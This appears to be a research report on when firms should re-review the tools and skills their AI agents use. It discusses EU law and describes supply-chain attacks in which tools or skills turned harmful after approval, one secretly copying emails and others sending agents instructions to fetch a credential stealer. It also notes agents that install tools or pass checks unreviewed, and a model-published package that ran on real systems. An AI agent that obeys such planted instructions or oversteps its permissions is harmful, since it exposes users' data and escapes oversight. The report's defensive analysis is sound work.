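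Combinations of tools make that evidence harder to produce. A class of 20 tools has 190 possible pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), before counting larger groups. The provider can't realistically test them all, so it has to rely on limits that hold for every combination. Nannini and colleagues argue that such limits belong in the software that connects the agent to its tools, because a model might not follow an instruction such as "do not delete files". If the connection to a calendar offers no way to read applications, that limit holds whichever calendar the employer chooses.

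Even a well-drawn boundary can fail when systems depend on each other. In Schnurr's hospital, the supplier had declared its update in advance, so the update probably did not count as a substantial modification of the risk-scoring system. The harm could still arise in the ward alarms, which the supplier's plan didn't cover.

### Office assistants have no baseline

The accounts department's agent, which reads invoices and sends emails, probably isn't high-risk. In Nannini and colleagues' survey of common agents, a personal assistant that manages email and calendars is subject to transparency and data protection rules, but not the high-risk rules. Even an accounting agent that processes invoices and triggers payments is high-risk only if it also does something like assess people's creditworthiness.

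The provider of the office agent therefore has no duty to carry out a conformity assessment, and Article 43(4) can't require a second one. Even if the agent gained `pay_invoice`, the Act would not require anybody to reassess it. Schnurr describes the general problem as the lack of an assessed baseline. The test in Article 3(23) compares a system with what its provider assessed, and most office assistants have no initial assessment to compare against.

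A provider doesn't get this exemption automatically. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose assistant counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of uses and doesn't consistently exclude the high-risk ones. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the assistant ranking job applicants. The draft isn't binding, but if the Commission keeps this approach, many products sold as assistants for every department would need either clearer limits or a conformity assessment.

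A provider wouldn't avoid the rules by splitting an agent into parts, either. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats linked agents as a single system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. Keeping a person involved in the decision doesn't remove high-risk status.

High-risk use is harder to identify when a general assistant takes on part of a high-risk task. If personnel staff rank applicants by hand but have the assistant summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills, Schnurr finds it unclear whether this is close enough to recruitment to count as high-risk. An agent might also start doing recruitment work without anyone choosing to use it for that. For example, if somebody asks it to clear a shared inbox that contains job applications, it might start rejecting applicants. Under Article 25, a party that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes its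 new provider, but Schnurr thinks this rule is poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the agent's own behaviour.

Another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may partly fill the gap. It sets security requirements for digital products, including standalone software, and has its own concept of substantial modification. An update that gave the office agent a new security weakness might therefore require a reassessment even though the agent isn't high-risk. The Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced non-binding guidance on substantial modification, among other concepts, in July 2026. But Nannini and colleagues note that the Act deals with cybersecurity and not with harm from a product's normal operation. A secure `pay_invoice` tool that pays the wrong supplier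 could fall outside it.

### The United States and Singapore

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Nannini and colleagues describe a related request for information that covers indirect prompt injection (hidden instructions in content an agent reads), data poisoning, agents' identities and governance controls. These topics bear on whether an agent can rely on its tools, but a request for information doesn't oblige anyone to reassess an agent. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI is voluntary, so it doesn't create a duty like the one in Article 43(4) either.

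## Whether a review stays valid after the tool changes

Supporters of the four views disagree about how long a review can be trusted. A registry that scans a tool once, before listing it, relies on the result still holding when people install the tool. Supporters of version pinning trust a review only for the version reviewed. A deployer that limits what its tools can reach allows for the possibility that the review is already out of date. The AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk agent rely on its assessment until there is a substantial modification.

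Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how these positions hold up. Each involved a tool or skill that looked harmless when people first examined it.

### An email package with fifteen clean versions

The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through a service called Postmark. It imitated a genuine server from the company ActiveCampaign, according to SC Media. No formal review of the package is known, but a developer who looked into it would have found working code and a publisher with a real name and many other projects. Koi found that the first 15 versions worked as described and did nothing else.

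Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to the publisher. Koi's monitoring software flagged the new behaviour. When Koi contacted the publisher, he deleted the package from npm, but ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* pointed out that this didn't help anyone who already had it.

Koi warned that a tool can be legitimate for months before turning into malware, but this one turned much faster. The Hacker News (2025) dates its first upload to 15 September, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. A firm that waited a month before installing any new package would have avoided it.

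The Hacker News put the total at 1,643 downloads, which includes the clean versions. Koi's estimate of 300 affected organisations is much less reliable. Koi assumed that 20 per cent of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each belonged to a different organisation, and it called this a guess.

### A skill that linked to a changeable page

In June 2026 the security firm AIR reported an experiment with a skill for designing web pages. The skill contained no harmful code, but it sent agents to an outside page, which AIR controlled, for setup instructions. According to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026), every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA.

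AIR then changed the page. The skill's file, which the scanners had checked, stayed the same. Agents that followed the new instructions gave AIR only the user's email address, because AIR had designed the test to be harmless.

The experiment became public because AIR announced it, not because a marketplace caught it. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. The figure is AIR's own, and the firm sells security products. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) traced the skill's submission and review on GitHub and found the file still online in September.

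Hoppe points out that a legitimate skill for new software could contain the same instructions. Only the address was wrong: it resembled that of a Google design tool but belonged to AIR. He thinks anyone who didn't already know Google's real address had no chance of noticing, which seems too pessimistic, since a reviewer could look it up. But even a link to the genuine page would leave part of the skill unreviewed, because Google can change its page too.

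### Copied skills that turned harmful within a week

skills.sh is a marketplace for skills that belongs to the cloud company Vercel. It lists skills but leaves the files in outside repositories, as *Context Matters* (2026) explains, so a publisher can change a skill after people have started installing it.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how a publisher used this in July 2026. The publisher copied a family of genuine skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. When installs began on 5 July, the copied files were identical to the originals, so a reviewer who compared them would have found no difference.

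On 11 July the publisher added a setup document in seven places, with instructions for agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys. The skills' main files still described legitimate tasks and only referred agents to the document.

Zenity Labs noticed three weeks later, on 1 August, while looking for malware to discuss in a conference talk. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of hearing about them. Users still had to delete their own copies, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

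By then the marketplace's counter showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family. That figure does not measure how many people the program affected, because one user could install several of the skills, which referred to one another, and the counter had been running for six days before the setup document appeared. Zenity Labs, which reported the figure, does not know the number of people affected.

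The same publisher also put two harmful packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. Security researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. Those packages contained the harmful code itself, whereas the skills contained instructions for fetching it. PyPI probably also has many more people watching it.

### Which controls would have caught the changes

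The table gives the earliest point at which each of the four approaches could have caught the change.

| | postmark-mcp | AIR's skill | skills.sh family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | On publication of version 1.0.16, by examining the new code | At listing, by checking who owned the linked page | On 11 July, by rescanning every file after the change |
| Pinning by the host | At the update to 1.0.16, if the pin covered the whole package | Never, because the file did not change | At the first update after 11 July, if the pin covered every file |
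| Limits set by the deployer | After the first copied email, from the mail service's logs | When the agent tried to open an unapproved address | When the agent tried to download the program |
| Provider's legal duty | Probably never | Probably never | Probably never |

The legal duty offers little protection here because none of these uses is high-risk in itself. Even the provider of a high-risk agent that used postmark-mcp would have to notice the update and then work out what the new line did.

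Pinning protects only a firm that already has a clean copy, since a team that first installed postmark-mcp at version 1.0.16 could have pinned the harmful version. Pinning the definition alone would also have missed the change because, according to Koi, the publisher added only that one line.

A deployer's limits work without a clean copy, and they would have caught both skills before the agent did anything harmful. These limits are weaker against postmark-mcp, because the package had a legitimate reason to contact the email service and the hidden copies went out with the genuine messages. A firm could have found the extra recipient in its email logs, but only after at least one email had leaked.

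A registry is the only one of the four that could have protected all newcomers to postmark-mcp and the skills.sh family. It would have had to repeat its check whenever the files changed, because both would have passed a scan on the day they were listed.

### Whether skills resist later changes

The two skill cases seem to contradict a claim by Noma Security. In a white paper described in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, Noma argues that skills resist harmful later changes because they are usually static files that people update by hand. A tool server set to fetch the latest version, by contrast, can receive new code every time the agent loads it.

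Noma is right about a file that a user has already saved. Someone who copied a Paperclip skill on 5 July and never updated it would still have had the clean text in August. But the listing on skills.sh changed, so people who installed the same skill under the same name a week later got different instructions.

AIR's skill bypassed the protection differently, by relying on a page that changed while the saved file stayed the same. A skill is therefore static only if the user keeps a fixed copy and that copy contains everything the agent must read or run.

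The comparison with servers also depends on the settings. A local tool server fixed at one version is about as static as a saved skill, as long as it doesn't load outside code when it runs. Skills lose the advantage Noma describes if the user's software updates them automatically.

*Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined software engineering skills on ClawHub and found that most had not been updated since their first release. One had reached 72 versions, though some publishers had released the same thing repeatedly.

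Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 84,200 agent skills and 750,898 recorded changes from GitHub for *How Agent Skills Evolve*. Successive changes to a skill came less than a week apart in 83.1 per cent of cases. They left out skills with three or fewer recorded changes, so the results don't measure how often a typical skill changes. The results do suggest that once somebody starts revising a skill, a review of it can go out of date within days.

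A newer version isn't necessarily safer. Huang and colleagues ran two scanners before and after 876 changes that were meant to improve security. Cisco's scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15.2 per cent of the changes and more after 12.5 per cent. The scanners may have missed some real improvements, but a firm can't assume that a security update will pass a check that the previous version passed.

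### Changed definitions and changed packages

In the three cases, postmark-mcp's code changed, while AIR and the skills.sh publisher changed instructions. None involved a publisher changing a tool's definition to mislead an agent after approval. Pinning a definition is best at catching that kind of change, so it would help to know whether it happens outside laboratories.

PolicyLayer, a company that sells controls for tool calls, looked for a confirmed real case with a named victim and had found none by 19 April 2026, according to its page *MCP rug pull*. The page lists working demonstrations, including one from April 2025 in which a server offered a harmless tool and replaced the definition the second time it loaded. PolicyLayer classifies postmark-mcp separately, as a compromised package. That is fair as far as the definition goes, though users who updated from a clean version did experience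 a change after approval.

No such case appears to have been confirmed since. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, fetched source code for 14,353 servers in the official MCP registry and searched the tool definitions for hidden instructions like those in published demonstrations. He found none, and calculated that at most 0.027 per cent of servers were likely to have them.

That limit is probably too low. Kraishan's scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories, and finding none in 4,238 would support a limit of roughly 0.09 per cent. He notes that disguised instructions could evade the search. The scan could also miss a short-lived change because it was a snapshot.

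The lack of confirmed cases is only slightly reassuring, because the official registry keeps no tool definitions and few hosts compare old definitions with new ones. A harmful change could therefore happen without anyone having the earlier text to prove it.

### How often definitions and permissions change

Ordinary changes to definitions are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 versions. Of the tools each server had at the start, 32.5 per cent had changed by the latest version and another 22.1 per cent were gone. Publishers had therefore changed or withdrawn more than half of the tools that a review of the first version would have covered. The servers had histories of different lengths, so these figures don't give a monthly rate.

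Even tool changes made without malicious intent can invalidate a review of whether an agent does its job properly. Liu and colleagues had a language model update 123 servers to imitate real releases. On the updated servers, GPT-5.4's task score fell by 13.7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4 per cent.

The best evidence on permissions comes from *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026). They installed 604 releases of 39 server packages and compared each tool's input format from one release to the next. Of the 1,197 changes they found, 580 left every old call valid. Software that tests only whether existing calls still work would have accepted those 580.

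Of those 580 changes, 412 let the agent supply an input it couldn't before. Many of these additions were probably harmless, so Ameur and colleagues looked for inputs that control what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. They found at least 76 changes that added or widened such an input. In one release of the Desktop Commander server, for example, a tool for running commands began letting the agent choose which program interprets them. A firm that had restricted the commands with one such program in mind could no longer rely on its restriction.

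Ameur and colleagues used automatic labelling to flag changes that gave the agent more authority. Most of the flagged changes came from two packages, and none came from the official reference servers. They present their numbers as proof that such changes happen, not as an estimate of how often they happen across all servers.

They also checked eight MCP products in September 2026 to see what happens when an approved tool starts accepting more. They could determine the behaviour of six, and none of those six asked the user to approve the tool again. For Claude Code they relied on the documentation, which may not match what the program does.

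### How long a registry entry stays current

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry for 89 days, during which 19,099 servers appeared. Within 30 days, 11.9 per cent of entries changed, but only 3.3 per cent changed their description. About three-quarters of the servers he observed at least ten times never changed their entry.

Extrapolating from the daily rate overstates how many servers change in a month. On a typical day, 1.465 per cent of entries changed. If every server were equally likely to change each day, the share that had changed after 30 days would be 1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰, or 35.8 per cent. That is three times what Bharti measured, because many changes were repeat changes to the same servers, and the most active 5 per cent produced 61 per cent of all changes.

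The more servers a firm uses, the more likely it is that at least one will change. Even at the lower figure of 11.9 per cent per server, and assuming that servers change independently, a firm with two servers would have about a 22 per cent chance of at least one changed entry within 30 days, and a firm with ten would have about a 72 per cent chance. New servers change more often than old ones, so a firm that likes to try new tools should expect its reviews to go out of date sooner.

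About 21 per cent of the 21,643 servers in Kraishan's snapshot had changed what they advertised, which is close to Bharti's result. Kraishan's own percentages are higher because he counted only the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1 per cent had changed what they advertised, and 40.6 per cent had done so "silently", meaning that the content changed while its identifiers stayed the same. Silent changes include those where a publisher merely rewrote a description.

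The two studies measure registry entries, not the tools themselves. Bharti stresses that a server with an unchanged entry can still offer different tools. *ProbeID* (2026) examines the tools' behaviour more directly, through repeated, identical calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools gave different answers, although every recorded server version stayed the same. This doesn't prove that a publisher changed the code, because at least one of the seven tools reports current conditions, so its answers should change anyway.

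Remote servers also disappear. Every week, Liu and colleagues checked 1,869 projects with remote servers, and the share that worked fell from 72.7 per cent in the first week to 52.0 per cent in the twelfth. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a separate audit in which 41.6 per cent of confirmed servers disappeared within three days. A server that has disappeared can't leak anything new, but the firm that used it may rush to replace the tool.

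### Changes of owner

None of these studies measures how often someone else takes control of a tool. Kraishan found 370 servers that kept their registry name but moved to a different web host. He thinks most of these moves were routine, but the registry doesn't show whether a company changed its hosting supplier or a stranger took over. Bharti counted 778 times that a server disappeared from the registry and came back, 12 of them with a different description. His data don't record who controlled the servers before and after.

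To measure this, researchers would have to choose a group of servers in advance and follow all of them, including those that later disappear. At each check, they would record who controls the publishing account, the web domain and any signing key. A company can be sold without any of these changing, so they would also need to ask publishers or search business records.

The same researchers could fetch each server's live tool list every day with the same login and save the full definitions. They could also save the code of local packages, but they would need the publisher's cooperation to see a remote server's code.

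## Which changes should reopen a review

Tools change so often that a firm can't give every change a full review, but some changes undo the reasons for approving the tool. The firm needs re-review triggers, which are changes or events that suspend a tool's approval until someone reviews it again.

Four main kinds of trigger can reopen a review: any change, a change that widens what a tool can do or reach, a change outside limits the firm declared in advance, and either a fixed date or a buildup of enough small changes.

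### Any change at all

Under the strictest rule, an approval covers only what the reviewer saw, so any change ends the approval. Pinning follows this rule. Software can apply it without judging whether a change matters, which makes it reliable and fairly easy to set up.

mcp-warden's *What is an MCP rug pull?* describes a program that applies the rule whenever programmers submit new code. It compares a server's current tools with a signed record of the approved ones. If anything differs, the build fails, and the changed server doesn't reach the agents until a person has read the change and recorded a new approval.

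The rule misses any change that the record leaves out. For example, a record of tool definitions won't show that the code behind an unchanged definition is new, or that an administrator has given the agent's login more access.

The main drawback is how much of reviewers' time the rule takes. The invented firm with 96 tools would need about 250 reviews a year. At an hour each, that is more than six working weeks, mostly spent on harmless changes. The firm would also have to wait for security fixes, because each fix must be reviewed too.

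The rule is nearly useless for a tool server that is still being built, because its programmer may reword the descriptions repeatedly and each edit sets off an alert. trackr.live recommends keeping such servers out of the alert system, and calls them the most common reason firms switch these alerts off in the second month. That claim is one practitioner's opinion, not a measurement, but it is consistent with how people respond to too many permission prompts.

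### Changes with and without a new version number

A firm can sort many of these changes by checking the version number. Suppose the publisher of a local tool server replaces version 1.4.2 with 1.5.0 and rewords three tool descriptions. Software normally changes this way, so trackr.live would queue the new descriptions for re-approval. It would alert the security team immediately only if a description changed but the version number didn't.

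Publishers usually number their releases so that customers can tell which one they have and report faults in it. If a tool's definition changes but the version number doesn't, the publisher may have skipped its usual release process, or somebody else may have altered the server. The change may also be innocent. The operator of a remote server may update it every day and rarely change the number, and a database server may offer new tools because a customer has added tables. It helps to know how each publisher normally behaves.

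To illustrate how much the version number can reveal, suppose publishers make 1,000 harmless changes to definitions, 950 of them with a new version number, and attackers make 10 harmful changes, five of them with a new number.

| | Harmless changes | Harmful changes | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version number | 950 | 5 | 5 ÷ 955 = 0.5% |
| Same version number | 50 | 5 | 5 ÷ 55 = 9.1% |

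A change without a new version number is about 17 times as likely to be harmful as a change with one, so the security team should look at it first. But half of the harmful changes still come with a new version number, because an attacker who controls the publisher's account can assign one too. For example, the line of code that made postmark-mcp copy people's emails arrived in a properly numbered release, 1.0.16. A new version number therefore shouldn't exempt a change from review.

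trackr.live also suggests scanning the changed text for instructions addressed to the model or references to files that hold passwords. It would use the scan only to raise the priority of a change that the fingerprint has already revealed. Used alone, the scan would flag many honest tools whose descriptions have good reason to mention files and keys.

### A change that widens what the tool can do

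A less demanding rule reopens the review only when a change gives the tool new powers or lets it reach more data, people or systems. Under this rule, adding a tool that deletes invoices would require a new review, but correcting a spelling mistake would not.

Software can do part of this sorting. mcp-warden separately reports looser input formats, new server capabilities, added or removed tools, and changes to the server's identity, and it gives each a severity. An input format becomes looser when, for example, a required field becomes optional or a list of permitted values gets longer. In one of mcp-warden's examples, a tool for reading notes gains a field that accepts any file path on the disk. The tool can then read every file the server can open, although it still looks like a tool for reading notes.

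The office agent's `send_email` could change in the same way. If its supplier adds an optional `bcc` field, every old call still works, but the agent can now send hidden copies to anyone.

The rule could save a great deal of work. In Ameur and colleagues' study, about 34 per cent of changes to input formats let the agent supply a new input, and at least 6 per cent widened a sensitive one. If the same shares applied to the firm's 250 changes a year, the firm would do about 86 reviews under the broader definition of widening and about 16 under the narrower one. Both figures are probably too low, because the shares exclude changes that broke some old calls, some of which may also have widened the tool.

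Most of the changes this rule misses are changes in wording. The one-word change from "after" to "before" in the description of `send_email` does not affect the input format, so a program that compares formats does not detect any widening. A tool can also cause problems by doing less. If `read_invoices` stops marking which invoices are disputed, the agent may write to the wrong suppliers.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act uses a similar idea to decide when a software update is a substantial modification. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the European Commission's final guidance of July 2026 directs manufacturers to consider whether an update:

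- introduces new threat vectors, which are new routes for an attack;
- enables new attack scenarios;
- materially alters the product's risk profile;
- changes the potential impact of attack scenarios that the manufacturer had already identified.

Whether an update should reopen a review depends on its effects, not its size. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) points out that a small convenience, such as a login that stays active or a button for exporting diagnostic data, can expose data or add a new interface. A security patch can change a lot of code without being a substantial modification, as long as it adds no new risk and doesn't change the product's purpose. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that had lobbied on the draft, welcomed the final text partly because routine fixes are now less likely to cause disproportionate paperwork.

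SCHUTZWERK sells security assessments, so it benefits if manufacturers take the test seriously, but the questions it recommends for each release are sensible and would suit a firm reviewing somebody else's tool. The firm could ask which interfaces, data flows, privileges and outside components have changed, what new abuse the changes make possible, and whether the old risk assessment is still accurate. If the tool is remote, the firm would have to get the answers from its publisher and trust them.

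The legal test often won't apply to such a tool, though a firm can still use the test's criteria. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Act generally doesn't cover software that customers only access remotely. The Act can also exclude free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

Orrick notes that the Act, like the Blue Guide, doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests of anything a modification didn't affect. Similarly, a reviewer who sees that `send_email` has gained a `bcc` field could save time by testing only the new field and the rules on recipients, leaving the rest of the earlier review in place.

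### A change outside limits declared in advance

A firm can also decide beforehand which changes it will accept. For example, it might allow its office agent to read invoices and calendars and to email suppliers at addresses already on file, but never to make payments or delete anything. It might also require that all the agent's tools come from the two current publishers. The firm then accepts and logs any change within these limits, and reopens the review for any other change.

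EU product law has worked with this idea for years. According to Schnurr, the Commission's Blue Guide treats a modified product as a new one if it meets three criteria:

1. The modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
3. Somebody makes the product available or, where relevant, puts it into service.

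Under the third criterion, if the host has received a new version of `send_email` but is holding it back from the model, that version is not yet in service. The firm can wait to review it until a reviewer has time.

The Cyber Resilience Act's wording is stricter in one respect. The Blue Guide joins its criteria with "and", so a change that the manufacturer foresaw does not make a new product even if it raises the risk. The text in Prighter's *Recital 39* joins its main conditions with "or", so an update counts if it changes the product's purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, changes the hazard, or increases the cybersecurity risk. Read literally, the recital would cover the addition of `bcc` even if the manufacturer had planned it from the start, which the Blue Guide would not. The Commission's draft guidance seems to have narrowed the gap. According to the law firm Addleshaw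 Goddard, the Commission told manufacturers to consider whether the original risk assessment had already addressed the new risks.

The stricter wording seems the better model for an office firm. A firm that expected a change has good reason not to be alarmed by it, but the change may still be unsafe.

Regulators of medical devices have gone furthest with plans agreed in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to consider whether a change to its device requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's guidance on this question, which Innolitics reproduces, concerns the 510(k), a notice in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, the manufacturer can also submit a "predetermined change control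 plan" with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, changes that follow it need no new submission.

For devices that use AI, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. A firm could write a much shorter plan for its calendar tool, listing the changes it expects, such as new wording and more time zones, and requiring every new version to book, move and cancel a meeting in a dummy account. The plan would also note the worst likely result, perhaps a missed meeting. If that result were a leak of every supplier's prices, the tool would be a poor candidate for advance approval.

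The comparison with medical devices is imperfect because a device manufacturer writes the plan, makes the change and runs the tests itself. A tool's publisher has usually never seen the firm's limits and has no reason to keep to them, so the firm must check for itself whether a change is within them. It can do this reliably only where software enforces the limit, for example through a login that can't pay invoices.

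Limits on one tool can also miss harm elsewhere, as with the ward alarms in Schnurr's hospital, and limits that are too broad catch hardly anything.

Most of the work comes at the beginning, when somebody has to think through what each tool can do and build the tests. This is probably worthwhile for a tool that 500 people use every day, but not for one that a single clerk opens twice a year.

### A fixed date, or many small changes

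A review can also expire after a set period, say three months, whether or not anything has changed. This is easy to administer, and it catches developments that no tool list shows, such as the publisher going out of business or researchers discovering a new kind of attack.

A scheduled review catches these changes only if the reviewer looks for them. Orrick explains that manufacturers under the Cyber Resilience Act must check whether new threats call for new tests, as well as repeating the same tests at intervals. How often they test should depend on the product's risk. A firm could reasonably review `send_email` every month and the calendar tool once a year.

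Reviewing tools only on fixed dates delays the discovery of harmful changes. If such changes are equally likely on any day, a reviewer who checks quarterly and recognises them will find them after about six and a half weeks on average. A quarterly review would probably have come too late for postmark-mcp and the harmful skills on skills.sh, which researchers found within weeks.

It also saves less work than one might expect. If 5 per cent of the tools change each week and every tool is equally likely to change, then 1 − 0.95¹³, or 48.7 per cent, will have changed at least once after 13 weeks. That is about 47 of the firm's 96 tools, or nearly 190 reviews a year, compared with 250 under the strictest rule. The saving comes from reviewing several changes to the same tool together. It should be larger in practice, because Bharti found that most changes come from a small group of servers.

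Review dates work well alongside a count of small changes. Suppose `send_email` gains a `cc` field in April, support for attachments in May and support for long address lists in June. Each is a reasonable feature for a mail tool, and a reviewer might approve all three without hesitation. But together they let one mistaken call send a folder of invoices to a hundred people.

A reviewer who compares June's definition only with May's will see one modest change and miss the two before it. The firm should therefore keep the version from the last full review, in March, and compare each new version with it. Schnurr's proposed check on whether small updates add up would need a fixed starting point like this.

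The firm could assign points to each change and require a full review when the total reaches a threshold. For example, a reworded description could count for one point, a new field for three and a new tool for ten, with the threshold at ten. These numbers are arbitrary, and no scoring system will detect that two particular changes are dangerous together, but it would at least make somebody look at the whole agent from time to time. One total for the agent works better than a separate total for each tool, since the dangerous combination may involve tools from different publishers.

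### Criteria proposed for the AI Act

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act already combines two of these triggers. The change must be one the provider did not foresee, and it must affect the system's compliance or purpose. The Act leaves open how large the effect has to be. Schnurr proposed some criteria in his June 2026 paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members are regulators and companies.

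He suggests that a change is likely to affect compliance if it adds functions that create new or greater risks, or if it significantly affects the system's performance or qualities such as bias, robustness and interpretability. Regulators could support these criteria with numerical thresholds where feasible, though he warns against thresholds that favour a particular technology.

Schnurr also sorts changes by where they occur. His four layers apply quite naturally to the office agent, even though it probably isn't high-risk.

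| Layer | Some of Schnurr's examples | A similar change to the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Further training on different data; new kinds of input | The agent's developer replaces the underlying model |
| System | Added external tools; new data sources; revised standing instructions | A publisher adds a deletion tool |
| Safeguards | Replaced filters; altered safety thresholds | An administrator turns off the prompt before each email |
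| Organisation | Changes to human oversight or to who monitors the system | The employee who reads tool changes leaves and nobody takes over |

The changes in the last two rows come from the firm itself, so a trigger that covers only publishers' updates will miss them. For example, the personnel department at Schnurr's retailer uses the supplier's settings page to adjust how the system scores applicants and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the system's risks, even though nobody has touched the code or the training data.

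Schnurr also suggests two lists, one of changes that normally count as substantial and one of changes that normally don't. EU guidance on medical devices already gives examples of both for software, along with a flowchart. Lists are easier for engineers to use than abstract criteria, and Schnurr wants the guidance to serve engineering teams as much as lawyers. But a list is little help with a change like "a new optional field", because whether it is substantial depends on what the field does.

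The companies that supported or contributed to Schnurr's series (Booking.com, Apple and Microsoft) have an interest in lighter rules, but his criteria are close to those already in EU product law.

The Commission has not yet settled these points. The AI Act requires it to write guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*), and it promised them for 2026 in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* (European Commission). They do not appear to have been published. The draft guidelines the Commission released on 19 May 2026 cover which systems are high-risk, not which changes reopen an assessment. For now, providers have to work from the text of the Act and from guidance on other laws.

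### Seven changes to the office agent

The table applies the four triggers to seven changes. It assumes that the host compares tool definitions with a stored record, and that the firm has declared the limits described above and does a full review every quarter.

| Change | Any change to a definition | Wider powers or reach | Outside the declared limits | Fixed date or accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
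| Corrected spelling in `send_email` | Reopens | No | No | Adds little to the count |
| New optional field in `send_email` | Reopens | Reopens for `bcc`, but not for `font_size` | Reopens if it allows addresses not on file | Adds to the count |
| New tool, `delete_invoice` | Reopens | Reopens | Reopens | Probably too late if it is the only trigger |
| Wider credentials that let the invoice login make payments | No | Reopens if the firm monitors its accounts | Reopens if the firm monitors its accounts | Found at the next review if it covers logins |
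| New owner of the invoice server | No | No | Reopens if the firm hears of the sale | Found at the next review if somebody checks |
| Altered code behind the same definition of `read_invoices` | No, unless the record covers a local package's code | Only if somebody examines the code | Only if the code runs into an enforced limit | Perhaps, if the reviewer tests the tool |
| Replaced underlying model | No | Unclear, since the tools are the same | Reopens unless the limits allow for it | Found at the next review |

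The strictest trigger catches all of the first three changes but, for a remote tool, none of the other four. The problem is mainly what the rule covers. Most of the software described so far compares tool definitions, which the last four changes don't alter.

Wider credentials are the easiest of the four changes to handle because the firm grants them itself. An administrator who receives a request to expand the invoice login can forward it to whoever approved the agent, which takes almost no effort. Expanding the login matters more than most changes to tool definitions because, once it allows payments, the publisher can let the agent spend the firm's money with a single update.

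A change of owner is harder to detect. The server's address or signing key may change after a sale, and mcp-warden would report a change in the server's identity. But if the buyer keeps the company name, address and key, the firm may learn of the sale only from the news. It should then reopen the review even if the tool is the same, because it approved the remote tool partly because it trusted the people who ran it.

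A firm can combine several triggers. The host can immediately hold back new tools, widened inputs, and any definition that changed without a new version number. Reworded definitions that come with a new version can wait in a queue, and if the tool runs locally, the firm can keep using the old version in the meantime. Requests for wider credentials and notices of a new model can go to the same reviewer, who also compares the whole agent with its last full review every quarter. This takes more work than the widening rule alone but much less than a full review after every change, and the urgent part is small enough to do properly.

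Replacing the model is the least settled case. Schnurr considers a supplier that swaps the model inside the recruitment system for a newer one, which significantly affects the system's accuracy. In his view, whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update or the exception for systems that keep learning covers it. The office agent keeps the same tools and credentials, but the new model may use them differently, for example by sending an email that the old model would only have drafted.

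A firm could allow for new models in advance by requiring each one to pass a set of test tasks, but a small set can miss infrequent mistakes. Suppose a new model sends an email it shouldn't in 1 per cent of tasks. Its chance of passing 100 independent tests without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the agent then handles 1,000 tasks in its first month, the firm should expect about ten wrong emails. The firm would need about 300 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching such a model. For an agent that emails suppliers all day, it could reasonably automate that many, or it could run fewer and have a person confirm every email for the first few weeks.

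## When an agent installs the tool

Publishers and administrators can change an agent's tools, but the agent can also change them on its own, often for a sensible reason. Suppose an accounts clerk asks the office agent how much the firm owes its suppliers this month, in euros. Two of the invoices are in Swiss francs and one is in yen, and the agent has no tool for converting currencies.

### Four ways to get a missing tool

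The agent could search a registry. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, one command searches ClawHub for a word such as "currency" and another installs a result. ClawHub's block on malicious skills still applies. If a release is risky but not malicious, an automated command must include a flag confirming that somebody has reviewed it. However, an agent that can run commands may be able to add the flag even if nobody has reviewed the release.

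An agent could write the tool itself. It might work out how to look up an exchange rate, convert the three invoices and save the procedure as a skill. The firm can read the whole skill, but no registry or outside publisher has examined it. Agents can also publish tools for others. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that a package published by one of the company's models had run on 15 real systems.

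The agent could also edit the host's settings to add a tool server. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration reference*, changes to these settings take effect without a restart, so the agent might have the new tool before it answers the clerk.

Finally, the office agent could get the tool from another agent. OpenClaw keeps some skills in folders for a single agent and others in folders shared by every agent on the machine. If the firm's IT support agent put a converter in a shared folder, the office agent could find it there at the start of its next session.

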